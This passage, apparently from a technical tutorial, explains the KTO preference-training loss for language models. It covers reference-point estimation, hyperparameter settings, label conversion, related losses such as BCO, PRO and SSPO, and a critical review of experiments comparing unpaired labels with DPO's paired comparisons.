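2. They replaced the power curve with the logistic function, because the exponent made training numerically unstable. (The power curve is infinitely steep at the reference point, where every response starts.) The logistic function is also steepest at the reference point and flattens on both sides, and $\beta$ sets how quickly.
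3. They replaced the factor of 2.25 with two adjustable weights, $\lambda_D$ for desirable responses and $\lambda_U$ for undesirable ones.
4. For the reference point, they chose the policy's average log-ratio over its own responses, $z_0 = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$.

The result is

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(h_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - h_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

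$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big]$$

where $\lambda_y$ is the weight for the response's label and only keeps the loss from going below zero.

The best-policy formula shows what this reference point means. Under the best policy, $r(x,y) = \beta\,(h^*(x,y) + \log Z(x))$. Averaging both sides over the policy's own responses gives its average reward for the prompt, $\bar r(x) = \beta\,(z_0 + \log Z(x))$. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves

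$$\beta\,\big(h^*(x,y) - z_0\big) = r(x,y) - \bar r(x).$$

The unknown $Z(x)$ cancels, as it does in DPO, and KTO compares each response with the policy's average answer to the same prompt. This average rises as the policy improves, while an annotator's threshold for "good" stays fixed. In the leap-year example with $\beta = 1$, the best policy's average reward is 1.48, so B, with a reward of 1, is below the reference point even though it is marked good. If the data contained each of the four responses once, KTO would move this policy away from A and towards B and C, because the marks don't rank A above B or C.

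### Estimating the reference point

Calculating $z_0$ exactly would require sampling from the policy throughout training, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead take a batch of $m$ examples and match each prompt with the next example's response:

$$\hat z_0 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}\right), \qquad y_{m+1} = y_1.$$

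In a batch with the leap-year and warfarin questions, both models would calculate the probability of the warfarin answer as a reply to the leap-year question, and vice versa. This requires an extra pass through the models. Using the correctly matched responses would avoid that pass, but people have often picked them for being very good or very bad, so their log-ratios can be extreme. Training treats $\hat z_0$ as a constant, so it affects only how much weight each example gets.

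The estimate is biased for several reasons. The mismatched responses don't represent what the policy writes, since it would hardly ever answer a question about leap years with advice about drugs. The average can also be negative, although a KL divergence can't be, and replacing negative values with zero raises the estimate. But the estimate is too low if the policy learns to avoid bad responses whatever the prompt. Finally, all prompts in a batch share one value, so $Z(x)$ no longer cancels exactly. Ethayarajh and colleagues reply that a person's reference point would be biased too. They argue that people give too much weight to the outputs they judged most recently, but even if that is true, it gives no reason to expect the two biases to match.

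A team can set $\hat z_0$ to zero and save the extra pass if it has already trained the model to imitate the good responses and uses that model as the reference, because the estimate quickly approaches zero anyway. A team that skipped imitation training, or used other data for it, needs the estimate. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) first trained a model to imitate the preferred responses, then saw the estimate collapse to zero early in KTO training. They treat this as a flaw in KTO in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, but Ethayarajh and colleagues expect the estimate to collapse after such imitation training.

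### What KTO learns from and what it ignores

An update raises the log-probability of a good response with weight $\lambda_D\,\beta\,s(1-s)$ and lowers that of a bad response with weight $\lambda_U\,\beta\,s(1-s)$, where $s = \sigma(\beta(h_\theta(x,y) - z_0))$. The table shows $s(1-s)$ for three good responses, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $z_0 = 5$. The last column gives DPO's weight for a pair in which the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's equals $h_\theta(x,y) - z_0$.

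| Log-ratio of the good response | $s$ | KTO factor $s(1-s)$ | DPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.989 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

In the first row, the policy has made a good response much less likely. DPO would give a comparable pair nearly its maximum weight, while KTO gives this response about 4% of its maximum weight.

This helps when the label is wrong. Suppose a user marks D as good by mistake, and hundreds of correct marks teach the policy to avoid rude answers like D. D's log-ratio falls, and the mistaken mark stops affecting training. But the same thing happens to a correct mark on an unusual response. If most of the data rewards reassuring answers, the policy may become less likely to give E's warning about warfarin, and the correct mark on E will then stop affecting training too. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower $\beta$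 and more passes through the data if the policy is missing difficult cases. With $\beta = 0.01$, the response at −40 keeps 95% of the maximum factor. To find out whether the examples that no longer affect training are mislabeled or just unusual, a team can list the good responses with $s$ below 0.05 and the bad ones with $s$ above 0.95 at the end of training, and have someone relabel a hundred of them.

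KTO tolerates labeling errors only up to a point. Every log-ratio is zero at the start of training, so a wrong label initially counts as much as a correct one. KTO gives it less weight only after other examples have pushed the model the other way. If annotators make the same mistake consistently, the other examples won't correct it.

KTO may also stop learning from long responses sooner than from short ones. A log-ratio of −40 on a 200-token response is a change of 0.2 per token. The same change per token on a 50-token response gives a log-ratio of −10, where the factor is 0.15, nearly 14 times its value at −40.

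KTO also discards some of the information in annotators' disagreement. If a share $p$ of annotators mark a response as good, the average loss with equal weights of 1 is $p(1-s) + (1-p)s$, which is linear in $s$. When $p$ is above one half, the loss is lowest at $s = 1$. A response that 55% of annotators like therefore has the same target as one that 95% like, although the policy moves towards the first more slowly. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO favours the majority's preferences, which conflicts with many theories of fairness.

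### Settings

| Setting | Starting point | When to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ for a model with 8 billion parameters | Lower for smaller models, higher for larger ones |
| $\beta$ | 0.1 | 0.01 to 0.1 if the model has already trained on the same data; 0.1 to 0.5 if the reference model is already strong |
| Batch size | 8 to 128 | At least two examples must pass through the model together to estimate $z_0$ |
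| $\lambda_D$, $\lambda_U$ | 1 and 1 | When the classes are unequal |

These recommendations come from Ethayarajh and colleagues, who found the learning rate to be the most important setting. The best learning rate for KTO is usually two to ten times the best rate for DPO, so a team that switches from DPO to KTO without raising the rate will probably undertrain the model. If the rate is too high, the log-ratios of both good and bad responses fall, when only those of the bad responses should.

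With $n_D$ good and $n_U$ bad examples, the rule for unequal classes is

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U} \le \frac32.$$

With one good response for every ten bad ones, this gives $\lambda_U = 1$ and $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. With equal weights, the bad examples would initially have ten times the total influence of the good ones. The range is a rule of thumb from experiments. A ratio of 4:3 worked best on a mixture of three datasets, and 1:1 worked best on UltraFeedback. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that a ratio below 1 may work better when avoiding bad outputs matters most, as in preventing toxic text.

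Large weights also magnify labeling errors. With $\lambda_D = 13$, one response wrongly marked as good initially affects training as much as 13 responses marked as bad, so it is more important to check the labels in the smaller class. Weights cannot make up for a missing class either. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained on good responses alone with $\beta = 0.01$, the results were close to those of plain imitation.

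### Turning pairs and scores into marks

Some data already has binary labels and needs no conversion. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), for instance, applies KTO to code with a binary label for each outcome. Most public datasets, however, contain pairs or scores, and each conversion to binary labels adds an assumption.

Ethayarajh and colleagues convert pairs to unpaired labels by marking every preferred response as good and every rejected one as bad, which they call a naive assumption. Both labels are correct only if the annotator's threshold for "good" lies between the two responses. The next table shows the labels this method gives for all six leap-year pairs, without noise, and the labels from marking scores of 4 and 5 as good.

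| Response | Correct mark | Marks from the six pairs | Mark from the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | 3 good | Good |
| B | Good | 2 good, 1 bad | Good |
| C | Good | 1 good, 2 bad | Bad |
| D | Bad | 3 bad | Bad |

Three of the twelve marks from pairs are wrong, and because KTO follows the majority, it would make C less likely. The converted marks measure how often a response beats the alternatives that annotators happened to see. If both responses to a prompt are dangerous, the less dangerous one is still marked good. The conversion also discards the fact that the two responses answered the same prompt, so differences in difficulty between prompts no longer cancel out.

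To convert scores into good-or-bad labels, a team has to choose a cutoff. Jung and colleagues converted the HelpSteer2 helpfulness scores by marking only the top score, 4, as good. This labeled 39% of the responses good and trained the policy to avoid responses with a 3 as firmly as those with a 0. In the leap-year example, a cutoff between 3 and 4 separates B from C, whose rewards differ by 0.5, but gives C and D the same label. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving more weight to scores far from the cutoff. With a cutoff of 3.5 and weights equal to the distance, D would count five times as much as C. This keeps some of the detail that a cutoff alone would lose, but again assumes that the steps on the scale are equally large.

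The team should choose the cutoff based on how it intends to use the policy. If users would accept a response with a score of 3, marking it as bad trains the policy away from acceptable answers. The team can also leave responses with scores next to the cutoff out of training, since annotators' standards differ most there.

### Removing parts of the loss

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested their design by training a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback with different versions of KTO. GSM8K is a set of school math problems, and BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

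| Version | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| $z_0$ fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| $\log\sigma$ in place of $\sigma$ | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| A straight line in place of $\sigma$ | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| No reference model, $\lambda_D = 1.75$ | 47.5 | 51.6 |
| $\lambda_D = 0.5$ | 47.0 | 30.5 |

The straight-line version lowered scores the most. It gives every example the same weight however far the policy has already moved, and Rafailov and colleagues likewise saw DPO degenerate without its weighting. The evidence for $z_0$ is weaker. All the GSM8K scores are multiples of 0.5, which suggests a test of 200 problems and a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a drop of 4 points could be chance. The version with $\log\sigma$ lost 11 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BBH, but all the versions seem to have used the same learning rate, and a different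 loss may need a different rate.

### What prospect theory contributes

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains KTO by saying that people feel losses more strongly than gains, so a thumbs-down should produce a stronger gradient than a thumbs-up. Yet the default weights it lists are both 1, which gives no loss aversion, and its recommended range for unequal classes even favours the good examples. Setting $\lambda_D$ to 0.5 makes a bad mark count twice as much as a good one, close to Kahneman and Tversky's ratio of 2.25, but in the table above this lowered scores by 6.5 points on GSM8K and 22.1 on BBH. In their theory, the heavier weight applies to any outcome below the reference point, whereas in KTO the weight depends on the label, whether the response is above or below that point.

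Diminishing sensitivity is far stronger in KTO than in people. At a distance of 45 from the reference point, Kahneman and Tversky's curve is still 63% as steep as at a distance of 1, while the logistic function with $\beta = 0.1$ is only 4% as steep as at a distance of 1. The logistic function therefore causes KTO to ignore extreme examples, and the gambling experiments provide little support for this behavior.

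The greater difficulty is that those experiments concerned money, whereas KTO applies the value function to a change in a response's probability, which users never see. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that people almost certainly value text differently from monetary gambles, and they leave finding the right value function to future work.

Prospect theory also holds that people misjudge probabilities, for example by overestimating the chance of extreme outcomes, and KTO leaves this out. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) added it to DPO, KTO and a reinforcement-learning method in *Humanline*. Their versions limit how far each token's probability ratio can move and regularly replace the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. With these changes, training on existing responses worked as well as training on newly generated ones for instruction-following. Most of the gain came from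 updating the reference model, which a team could try without accepting the psychology. Liu et al. assumed that people misjudge the probabilities of texts as they do those of gambles, but concede that the theory may not apply to text.

Prospect theory inspired a useful loss, but the evidence for using it comes from training results. Jung and colleagues derived a very similar loss without drawing on psychology.

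### Binary classifier optimisation

Jung and colleagues treat the policy as a classifier that predicts the mark from the log-ratio. Their loss, binary classifier optimisation or BCO, is the standard one for such a classifier:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[-\log\sigma(\beta h_\theta(x,y) - \delta)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\big[-\log\sigma(\delta - \beta h_\theta(x,y))\big]$$

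The reference point $\delta$ lies halfway between the average $\beta h_\theta$ for good responses and the average for bad ones, and it can be negative. A good response that the policy has made unlikely gets a weight of $1-s$, where $s$ is now measured from $\delta$. BCO therefore keeps learning from examples that KTO ignores, including mislabelled ones. If a share $p$ of annotators like a response, the loss is lowest at $s = p$, so BCO also preserves the difference between 55% and 95% approval.

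BCO has a close connection to DPO. Take a pair with $a = \beta h_\theta(x,y_w)$ and $b = \beta h_\theta(x,y_l)$, and multiply out:

$$\big(1+e^{\delta-a}\big)\big(1+e^{b-\delta}\big) = 1 + e^{b-a} + e^{\delta-a} + e^{b-\delta}.$$

The logarithm of the left side is the BCO loss on the two responses, and the logarithm of $1 + e^{b-a}$ is the DPO loss. The BCO loss is therefore always higher, and the sum of the two extra terms is smallest when $\delta$ is halfway between $a$ and $b$. Suppose both responses have become less likely, with $a = -1$ and $b = -3$. The DPO loss is then 0.13, while the BCO loss is 1.36 with $\delta = 0$ and 0.63 with $\delta = -2$. This argument applies only to two responses to the same prompt. For marks on unrelated prompts, there is no DPO loss to compare with, and a single $\delta$ can't cancel $Z(x)$ for every prompt.

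In Jung and colleagues' tests on HelpSteer2, BCO did better than KTO.

| Model and loss | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, KTO | 23.4 | 27.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, BCO | 28.6 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, KTO | 28.3 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, BCO | 30.5 | 50.6 |

The comparison was probably unfair to KTO. Both losses used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a tenth of what Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO. The paper's appendix also says that the extra weight of 1.58, meant to offset unequal class sizes, went to the bad marks, which were already the larger class. Unless that is a misprint, the good marks had about 40% of the total weight of the bad ones, instead of the 100% to 150% the rule calls for.

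The two groups' results also conflict. KTO with $\log\sigma$, which is BCO with a different reference point, did much worse than standard KTO, but in Jung and colleagues' experiments, the classifier loss with $\delta = 0$ performed about as well as KTO. Neither study settles which curve is better, so a team should try both and tune the learning rate separately for each.

### Splitting the DPO loss

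A third approach starts from DPO itself. As before, $\Delta$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the two log-ratios. Since $\log\sigma(\Delta) - \log\sigma(-\Delta) = \Delta$, the DPO loss on a pair is

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta) = -\tfrac12\Delta \;+\; \tfrac12\big[-\log\sigma(\Delta) - \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

The first term pushes the winning response up and the losing one down with constant force, as if they carried separate marks of +½ and −½. The bracketed term is the same whichever response won, and it grows as the log-ratios move apart. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) uses this split to train on pairs, good-or-bad marks or scores with a single loss, PRO, in which only the first term changes with the feedback format.

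The bracketed term needs no labels, so it can include responses that annotators never saw. PRO treats all of these as a single response, whose probability is whatever remains after subtracting the probabilities of the labelled responses from one. If the labelled responses all become less likely, this single response becomes more likely and the term penalises the change, a protection that DPO lacks. Guo and colleagues report that with one good label for every hundred bad ones, PRO performed comparably to training on balanced labels.

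*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) also modifies BCO to reduce the bias from reference points that depend on the batch. None of these losses has replaced the others, and they still differ most in their reference points.

### Diffusion language models

The losses above need the exact probability of a response, which diffusion language models can't supply. These models start from fully masked text and fill in the tokens over several steps, many at once. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) adapts KTO to use an estimate instead. The method masks random tokens in a response and measures how well the model predicts them. Averaging this over many maskings gives a lower bound on the log-probability. The difference between the policy's bound and the reference model's bound then replaces the log-ratio.

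The estimate is noisy, and passing it through a curved function such as the logistic biases the loss. Jindal and colleagues proved that the bias is limited by the amount of noise. They reduced the noise by using the same random masks for both models. They trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct on two datasets, and an AI judge preferred the result to the original model 65.9% and 62.3% of the time.

They replaced $z_0$ with the average log-ratio of the responses in the batch, each paired with its own prompt, which requires no extra pass. Across three settings, this raised the win rate by 5.3 to 9.3 points compared with using no reference point. They didn't test it against KTO's mismatched estimate. A batch average moves towards the larger class. With one good response at a log-ratio of +1 and ten bad ones at −1, the average is −0.82, whereas BCO's midpoint is 0.

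Jindal and colleagues then removed increasing shares of the good or the bad examples and adjusted the weights so that both classes kept the same total influence. Removing good examples lowered the win rate much more than removing bad ones. Weights can restore the influence of the missing examples but not their variety, so a team with few good responses will probably gain more from collecting new ones than from raising $\lambda_D$.

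## Whether unpaired labels can replace pairs

A team can train on marks alone, but whether it can stop collecting pairs depends on two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the KTO loss can match the DPO loss on the same preference data, with each pair split into a good mark and a bad one. The second is that marks given to single responses are as useful as comparisons. Most of the experiments test only the first claim.

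### The original experiments

In 2024 Ethayarajh and colleagues trained seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters on a mixture of three public preference datasets. DPO used the pairs, and KTO used the same responses, each labelled separately. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with the answers used for imitation training. When models had imitation training first, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without it, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but not on the four models from Pythia, an older open family.

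Without imitation training first, models trained with DPO gave much longer responses and often went on to invent whole conversations with the user. KTO kept responses at roughly their original length, and the two largest Llama models did about as well with KTO alone as with imitation training followed by KTO. This difference matters little to a team that always runs imitation training.

For the best-known result, Ethayarajh and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already had imitation training and trained it on UltraFeedback for one pass. TydiQA tests question answering in several languages.

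| Training | GSM8K | BBH | AlpacaEval 2 | TydiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 39.0 | 46.3 | 6.4 | 36.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 7.8 | 36.5 |
| KTO, both responses to each prompt | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 | 31.2 |
| KTO, one response to each prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 11.6 | 37.7 |

KTO led DPO by 13.5 points on GSM8K. If the test used a sample of 200 problems, as the scores suggest, that lead is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. KTO still led by 10 points with half the responses. But it did worse than DPO on TydiQA unless it used only one response per prompt.

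Both methods used DPO's default learning rate. KTO usually needs a higher rate, so this probably hurt KTO's results. DPO may not have been at its best either, because the default rate wasn't tuned and DPO barely changed the model's results on any of the four tests. Both methods also used the same batch size. If a batch held 32 pairs for DPO and 32 single responses for KTO, KTO made twice as many updates per pass through the data. That can't explain the whole gap, because KTO with one response per prompt would have made the same number of updates as DPO.

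Ethayarajh and colleagues also tested whether KTO depended on paired responses. They removed up to 90% of the good responses from a Llama 7B model's training data and raised $\lambda_D$ to compensate, and KTO still beat DPO trained on all the pairs. On the OpenAssistant dataset, they kept one response per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to the imitation answers 63.1% of the time, against 60.0% for DPO and 65.2% for KTO on all the data. The margins of error were about 3.6 points, so KTO on the smaller dataset did about as well as DPO. People saw a larger difference between the two full-data models, preferring KTO's answers 72.9% of the time and DPO's 62.1%, in 214 comparisons each.

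These checks show that KTO doesn't need both responses during training. But the labels still came from preference data, where "good" meant that a response had beaten another response to the same prompt, so the checks don't show that annotators can label a response without a second one to compare it with.

### Do contradictory labels favour KTO?

Ethayarajh and colleagues offer a theorem as one reason for KTO's success. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, and a share $p$ of the labels prefer $y_a$ to $y_b$ while the rest prefer $y_b$. The policy that minimises the DPO loss then satisfies

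$$\frac{\pi^*(y_a\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_b\mid x)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b\mid x)}.$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the first factor is $1.5^2 = 2.25$. If the probabilities of $y_b$ and $y_a$ were in the ratio 4 to 1 under the reference model, they are in the ratio 4 to 2.25 under the trained policy, which therefore still produces $y_b$ 64% of the time, although most labels mark $y_a$ as better. By contrast, when the two weights are equal, a KTO update always raises the probability of $y_a$ relative to $y_b$.

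DPO's result comes from the drift penalty. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 60% preference means a reward gap of $\log 1.5 = 0.41$. The best-policy formula multiplies the reference odds by $e^{0.41/\beta}$, which is again 2.25, so reinforcement learning with a perfect reward model and the same $\beta$ would produce the same policy. Under the penalty, overturning a strong tendency of the reference model takes stronger evidence, and $\beta$ sets how strong that evidence must be. The majority's response, $y_a$, becomes the more likely one when $\beta$ is below 0.29. With the common setting of 0.1, the factor is 58 and the policy gives $y_a$ 94% of the time.

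The theorem also compares the end point of DPO training with only the direction of a KTO update. Like KTO's, DPO's updates from the reference model raise the relative probability of $y_a$, and in the example they stop when its odds have risen from 1 in 4 to 2.25 in 4. KTO's updates have no such stopping point, however narrow the majority.

None of this counts against pairs as a format, because in the theorem KTO learns the majority preference from the same pairs, split into individual good or bad labels. Labels collected separately for each response might not show this preference as clearly. For example, if 90% of annotators called $y_a$ good and 85% called $y_b$ good, KTO would push both responses up.

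Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend DPO for preference data with little noise and few contradictions, and KTO for data with more of either. KTO tends to stop learning from examples that the rest of the data contradicts, which gives the advice some support. But their experiments compared whole datasets and didn't vary the noise. Swapping the labels on 10%, 20% and 30% of the pairs in one dataset would show whether KTO's lead over DPO grows as the labels get worse.

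### Later tests on data that began as pairs

Later comparisons have found smaller differences. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen2.5 models on pairs generated by self-play from GSM8K's training problems. DPO and KTO used the same prompts, responses, labels, learning rate and $\beta$. The settings were not tuned separately for each method, so they may have suited one method better than the other. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K test problems solved.

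| Parameters | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 34.0 | 33.8 |
| 1.5 billion, average of five runs | 49.8 | 50.5 |
| 3 billion | 14.4 | 15.3 |
| 7 billion | 83.9 | 80.2 |

The 3-billion-parameter models scored low because they often gave answers in the wrong format. At 1.5 billion parameters, the 95% interval for KTO's lead over DPO, based on variation between runs, is about −2.5 to +3.9 points. This rules out a lead as large as the original 13.5 points on this data, but not a moderate difference. DPO's lead at 7 billion has no usable estimate of variation between runs. Plain imitation of the reference solutions scored 54.4% at 1.5 billion, higher than both methods.

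Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) put much more effort into tuning in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They compared four losses that depend on the gap between two responses, including DPO, with four that treat each response separately. All eight used the same pairs and the same search over at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. On UltraFeedback with Llama 3.1 8B, the gap-based losses scored between 19.0 and 21.5 on Arena-Hard, and the others between 13.5 and 17.3. Mistral 7B showed the same division. There was no clear division with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the same data, and on a summarisation task most of the losses did about equally well.

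KTO wasn't among the eight, but APO-Zero was, and it is the KTO loss with equal weights and the reference point fixed at zero. It scored 17.3, against 19.0 for DPO, and the margins of error overlap. Fixing the reference point may have lowered its score, because the models' imitation training had used different data, and Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend estimating $z_0$ in that case. The effect is hard to predict, though. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) compared KTO with an unpaired version of APO-Zero and found that one loss was clearly better on each dataset, but neither was better overall.

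Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the separate losses waste some of the model's capacity. A gap-based loss pushes the two scores in a pair by equal and opposite amounts, so it doesn't push on their average. A separate loss also pushes on that average, even when the responses are already in the right order. On easy tasks the model has capacity to spare, and on very hard ones neither kind of loss improves the model much, so the difference should appear on tasks of intermediate difficulty. This explanation fits their results, but it is hard to use for prediction because a team can't easily tell in advance which tasks those are for its model.

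Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, also compared DPO and KTO, giving each method its own learning rate. They trained both for one pass on the same small sets of pairs from general, medical and business data. KTO had the higher length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score in nine of the 12 combinations of data and 7- or 8-billion-parameter models. Seven of the 12 gaps were smaller than one point, and the largest was 6.4 points in KTO's favour.

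A loss for unpaired labels can therefore match DPO on data that was originally paired, and which one performs better depends on the model and the dataset. A team that already has pairs has no general reason to split them, but trying both losses takes only computing time.

### Labels given to one response at a time

The closest test of separately given labels uses AI judges. In *Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Mistral 7B model wrote four responses to each of 13,559 prompts. Three copies of another model scored every response from 1 to 10, one for helpfulness, one for factual accuracy and one for conciseness. After a small deduction for flaws, a response counted as good if all three scores were at least 7 and as bad if all three were at most 4, provided the scores were also close together. Only 951 good and 920 bad responses qualified, 3.45% of the total.

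KTO could train on all 1,871 examples. The pairwise losses needed a good and a bad response to the same prompt, which left 742 pairs from 614 prompts. These losses included DPO, SimPO and ORPO, which combines imitation of the preferred response with a pairwise term. In MT-Bench, an AI judge scores answers to 80 multi-turn questions out of 10. The last column gives length-controlled win rates against an old OpenAI model.

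| Training | Labels | MT-Bench | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 7.41 | 93.2 |
| KTO | 1,871 marks | 7.50 | 95.5 |
| SimPO | 742 pairs | 7.38 | 93.8 |
| DPO | 742 pairs | 7.35 | 93.2 |
| ORPO | 742 pairs | 7.32 | 92.8 |

KTO did best, but it trained on more of the shared data than the pairwise methods did. With four responses per prompt, 742 pairs from 614 prompts can contain at most 1,356 different responses, so the pairwise methods left at least 515 of the 1,871 responses unused. KTO also made about 117 updates, while the pairwise methods made about 46. All four methods used the same learning rate, which was ten times the usual starting point for KTO and a hundred times the usual rate for DPO. Training changed only a small set of added parameters, which often calls for a higher rate, but there is no evidence that this rate suited both losses. Yao and colleagues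 say that the test doesn't compare the methods on equal numbers of samples.

The experiment does show that marks have a practical advantage, because a strict filter can keep a response even if no other response to that prompt passes. Training with KTO on only the responses in the 742 pairs would have shown how much this advantage contributed. Selection also mattered more than the loss. Training with KTO on 20,000 marks from UltraFeedback gave an MT-Bench score of 7.25, which was 0.25 lower than with the 1,871 selected marks. With a Llama model, even the selected marks lowered the score, from 7.85 to 7.80.

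The test is weaker evidence about comparisons, because its pairs came from the marks and nobody compared the responses directly. In the HelpSteer2-Preference experiments, DPO did worse on pairs made from scores than on direct comparisons, so a team that collected real comparisons might get better results than those from the 742 pairs.

Bansal and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5 is also relevant to separately collected labels, but it used seven-point scores instead of marks and had no consistent winner. None of these experiments trained one policy on people's marks and another on a different group's comparisons of the same responses. The claim that human marks can replace human comparisons is therefore largely untested.

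### A few pairs and many unpaired responses

A team that has both pairs and unpaired labels can add a pairwise loss to a loss for unpaired labels, or use a single objective that accepts both. *UNA* (2024) takes the second approach. It gives a thumbs-up a reward of 1 and a thumbs-down a reward of 0, then trains the policy's implied reward to match.

Lee and colleagues went further and added responses that nobody had judged. Their method, SSPO, uses SimPO's length-normalised reward. At each step it estimates how the rewards of winners and losers in the pairs are distributed, and finds the threshold that would misclassify the fewest. It labels an unjudged response good if its reward is above the threshold and bad if it is below. The total loss is

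$$\mathcal{L} = \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairs}} + (1-\gamma)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{unpaired}},$$

where $\gamma$ starts near 1 and decays during training, so that the pairs have the most influence while the threshold is still unreliable. This order is important because the unpaired loss pushes each response further to the side of the threshold it is already on. If the threshold puts a good response on the wrong side, training reinforces the mistake.

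The researchers used 611 or 6,113 pairs from UltraFeedback and 20,786 responses from UltraChat, a dataset made for imitation training. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores.

| Model and method | 611 pairs | 6,113 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 17.0 | 18.0 |
| Mistral 7B, KTO | 16.4 | 18.8 |
| Mistral 7B, SSPO | 26.7 | 30.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 12.1 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, KTO | 14.4 | 16.7 |
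| Llama 3 8B, SSPO | 14.8 | 20.7 |

The gains for Mistral were large, although the three methods scored within 0.1 points of one another on MT-Bench. The comparison favoured SSPO, which alone had the UltraChat prompts and responses, sometimes made two passes through the data instead of one, and had its decay rate tuned as well as its learning rate. DPO followed or accompanied by imitation of the same UltraChat responses would have been a fairer comparison. In one of the paper's examples, SSPO's instructions for sewing on a button have the same step-by-step format as an UltraChat answer to a similar question, a format that imitation could also have taught.

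A smaller test raises another doubt. The researchers labeled the shortest of ten random words as preferred and the longest as rejected. With ten pairs and 1,000 unpaired examples, SSPO classified 84% of test cases correctly, compared with 76% for SimPO. But SSPO still reached 76% after the researchers swapped half of the labels. Labels that are wrong half the time contain no information about which word is preferred, so that result must have another cause, such as chance or the choice of the best settings.

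SSPO's results suggest that unjudged responses can usefully supplement a small set of pairs. The results don't show how useful unpaired labels are, because no person or judge labeled the 20,786 responses.

### When each format is the better choice

Unpaired labels are the natural choice when most responses have no counterpart to compare them with. *ToolRec* (2026) uses a weighted form of KTO to train a phone assistant's query recommender, because collecting two labelled responses to the same input from live users is impractical. Similarly, if every attempt at a programming problem fails its tests, the attempts supply negative labels but no pair. KTO can use these labels, as *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* points out, but DPO can't. Unpaired labels also suit tasks with a clear standard that annotators apply consistently, and teams that need to know whether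 a response is acceptable at all.

Comparisons are the better choice when nearly all responses are acceptable and the team wants the best ones, because almost every response would be marked good. They also help when annotators agree on which response is better but not on what counts as good, or when prompts differ greatly in difficulty. If annotators will read two responses to the same prompt anyway, comparing near-equal responses gives more information about the difference in quality than marking each one, unless marks are much less noisy than comparisons.

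If these conditions point in different directions, a small trial can separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the labels:

1. Choose 2,000 prompts that resemble the planned data, and have the policy write two responses to each.
2. Randomly assign annotators to two groups with the same total hours. One group compares the two responses to a prompt. The other marks single responses, and nobody in it sees both responses to the same prompt. If a comparison takes 3 minutes and a mark takes 1.6, 50 hours give 1,000 comparisons or about 1,900 marks.
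3. Train one policy with DPO on the comparisons, one with KTO on the same comparisons split into marks, and one with KTO on the separately collected marks.
4. Give each policy the same number of tuning runs, but search higher learning rates for KTO. Choose the settings on a validation set, then repeat the best run with three random seeds.
5. Have new annotators judge the policies on 400 unseen prompts. They should both compare and mark the answers, since evaluation tends to favour the format used in training, and count serious errors.

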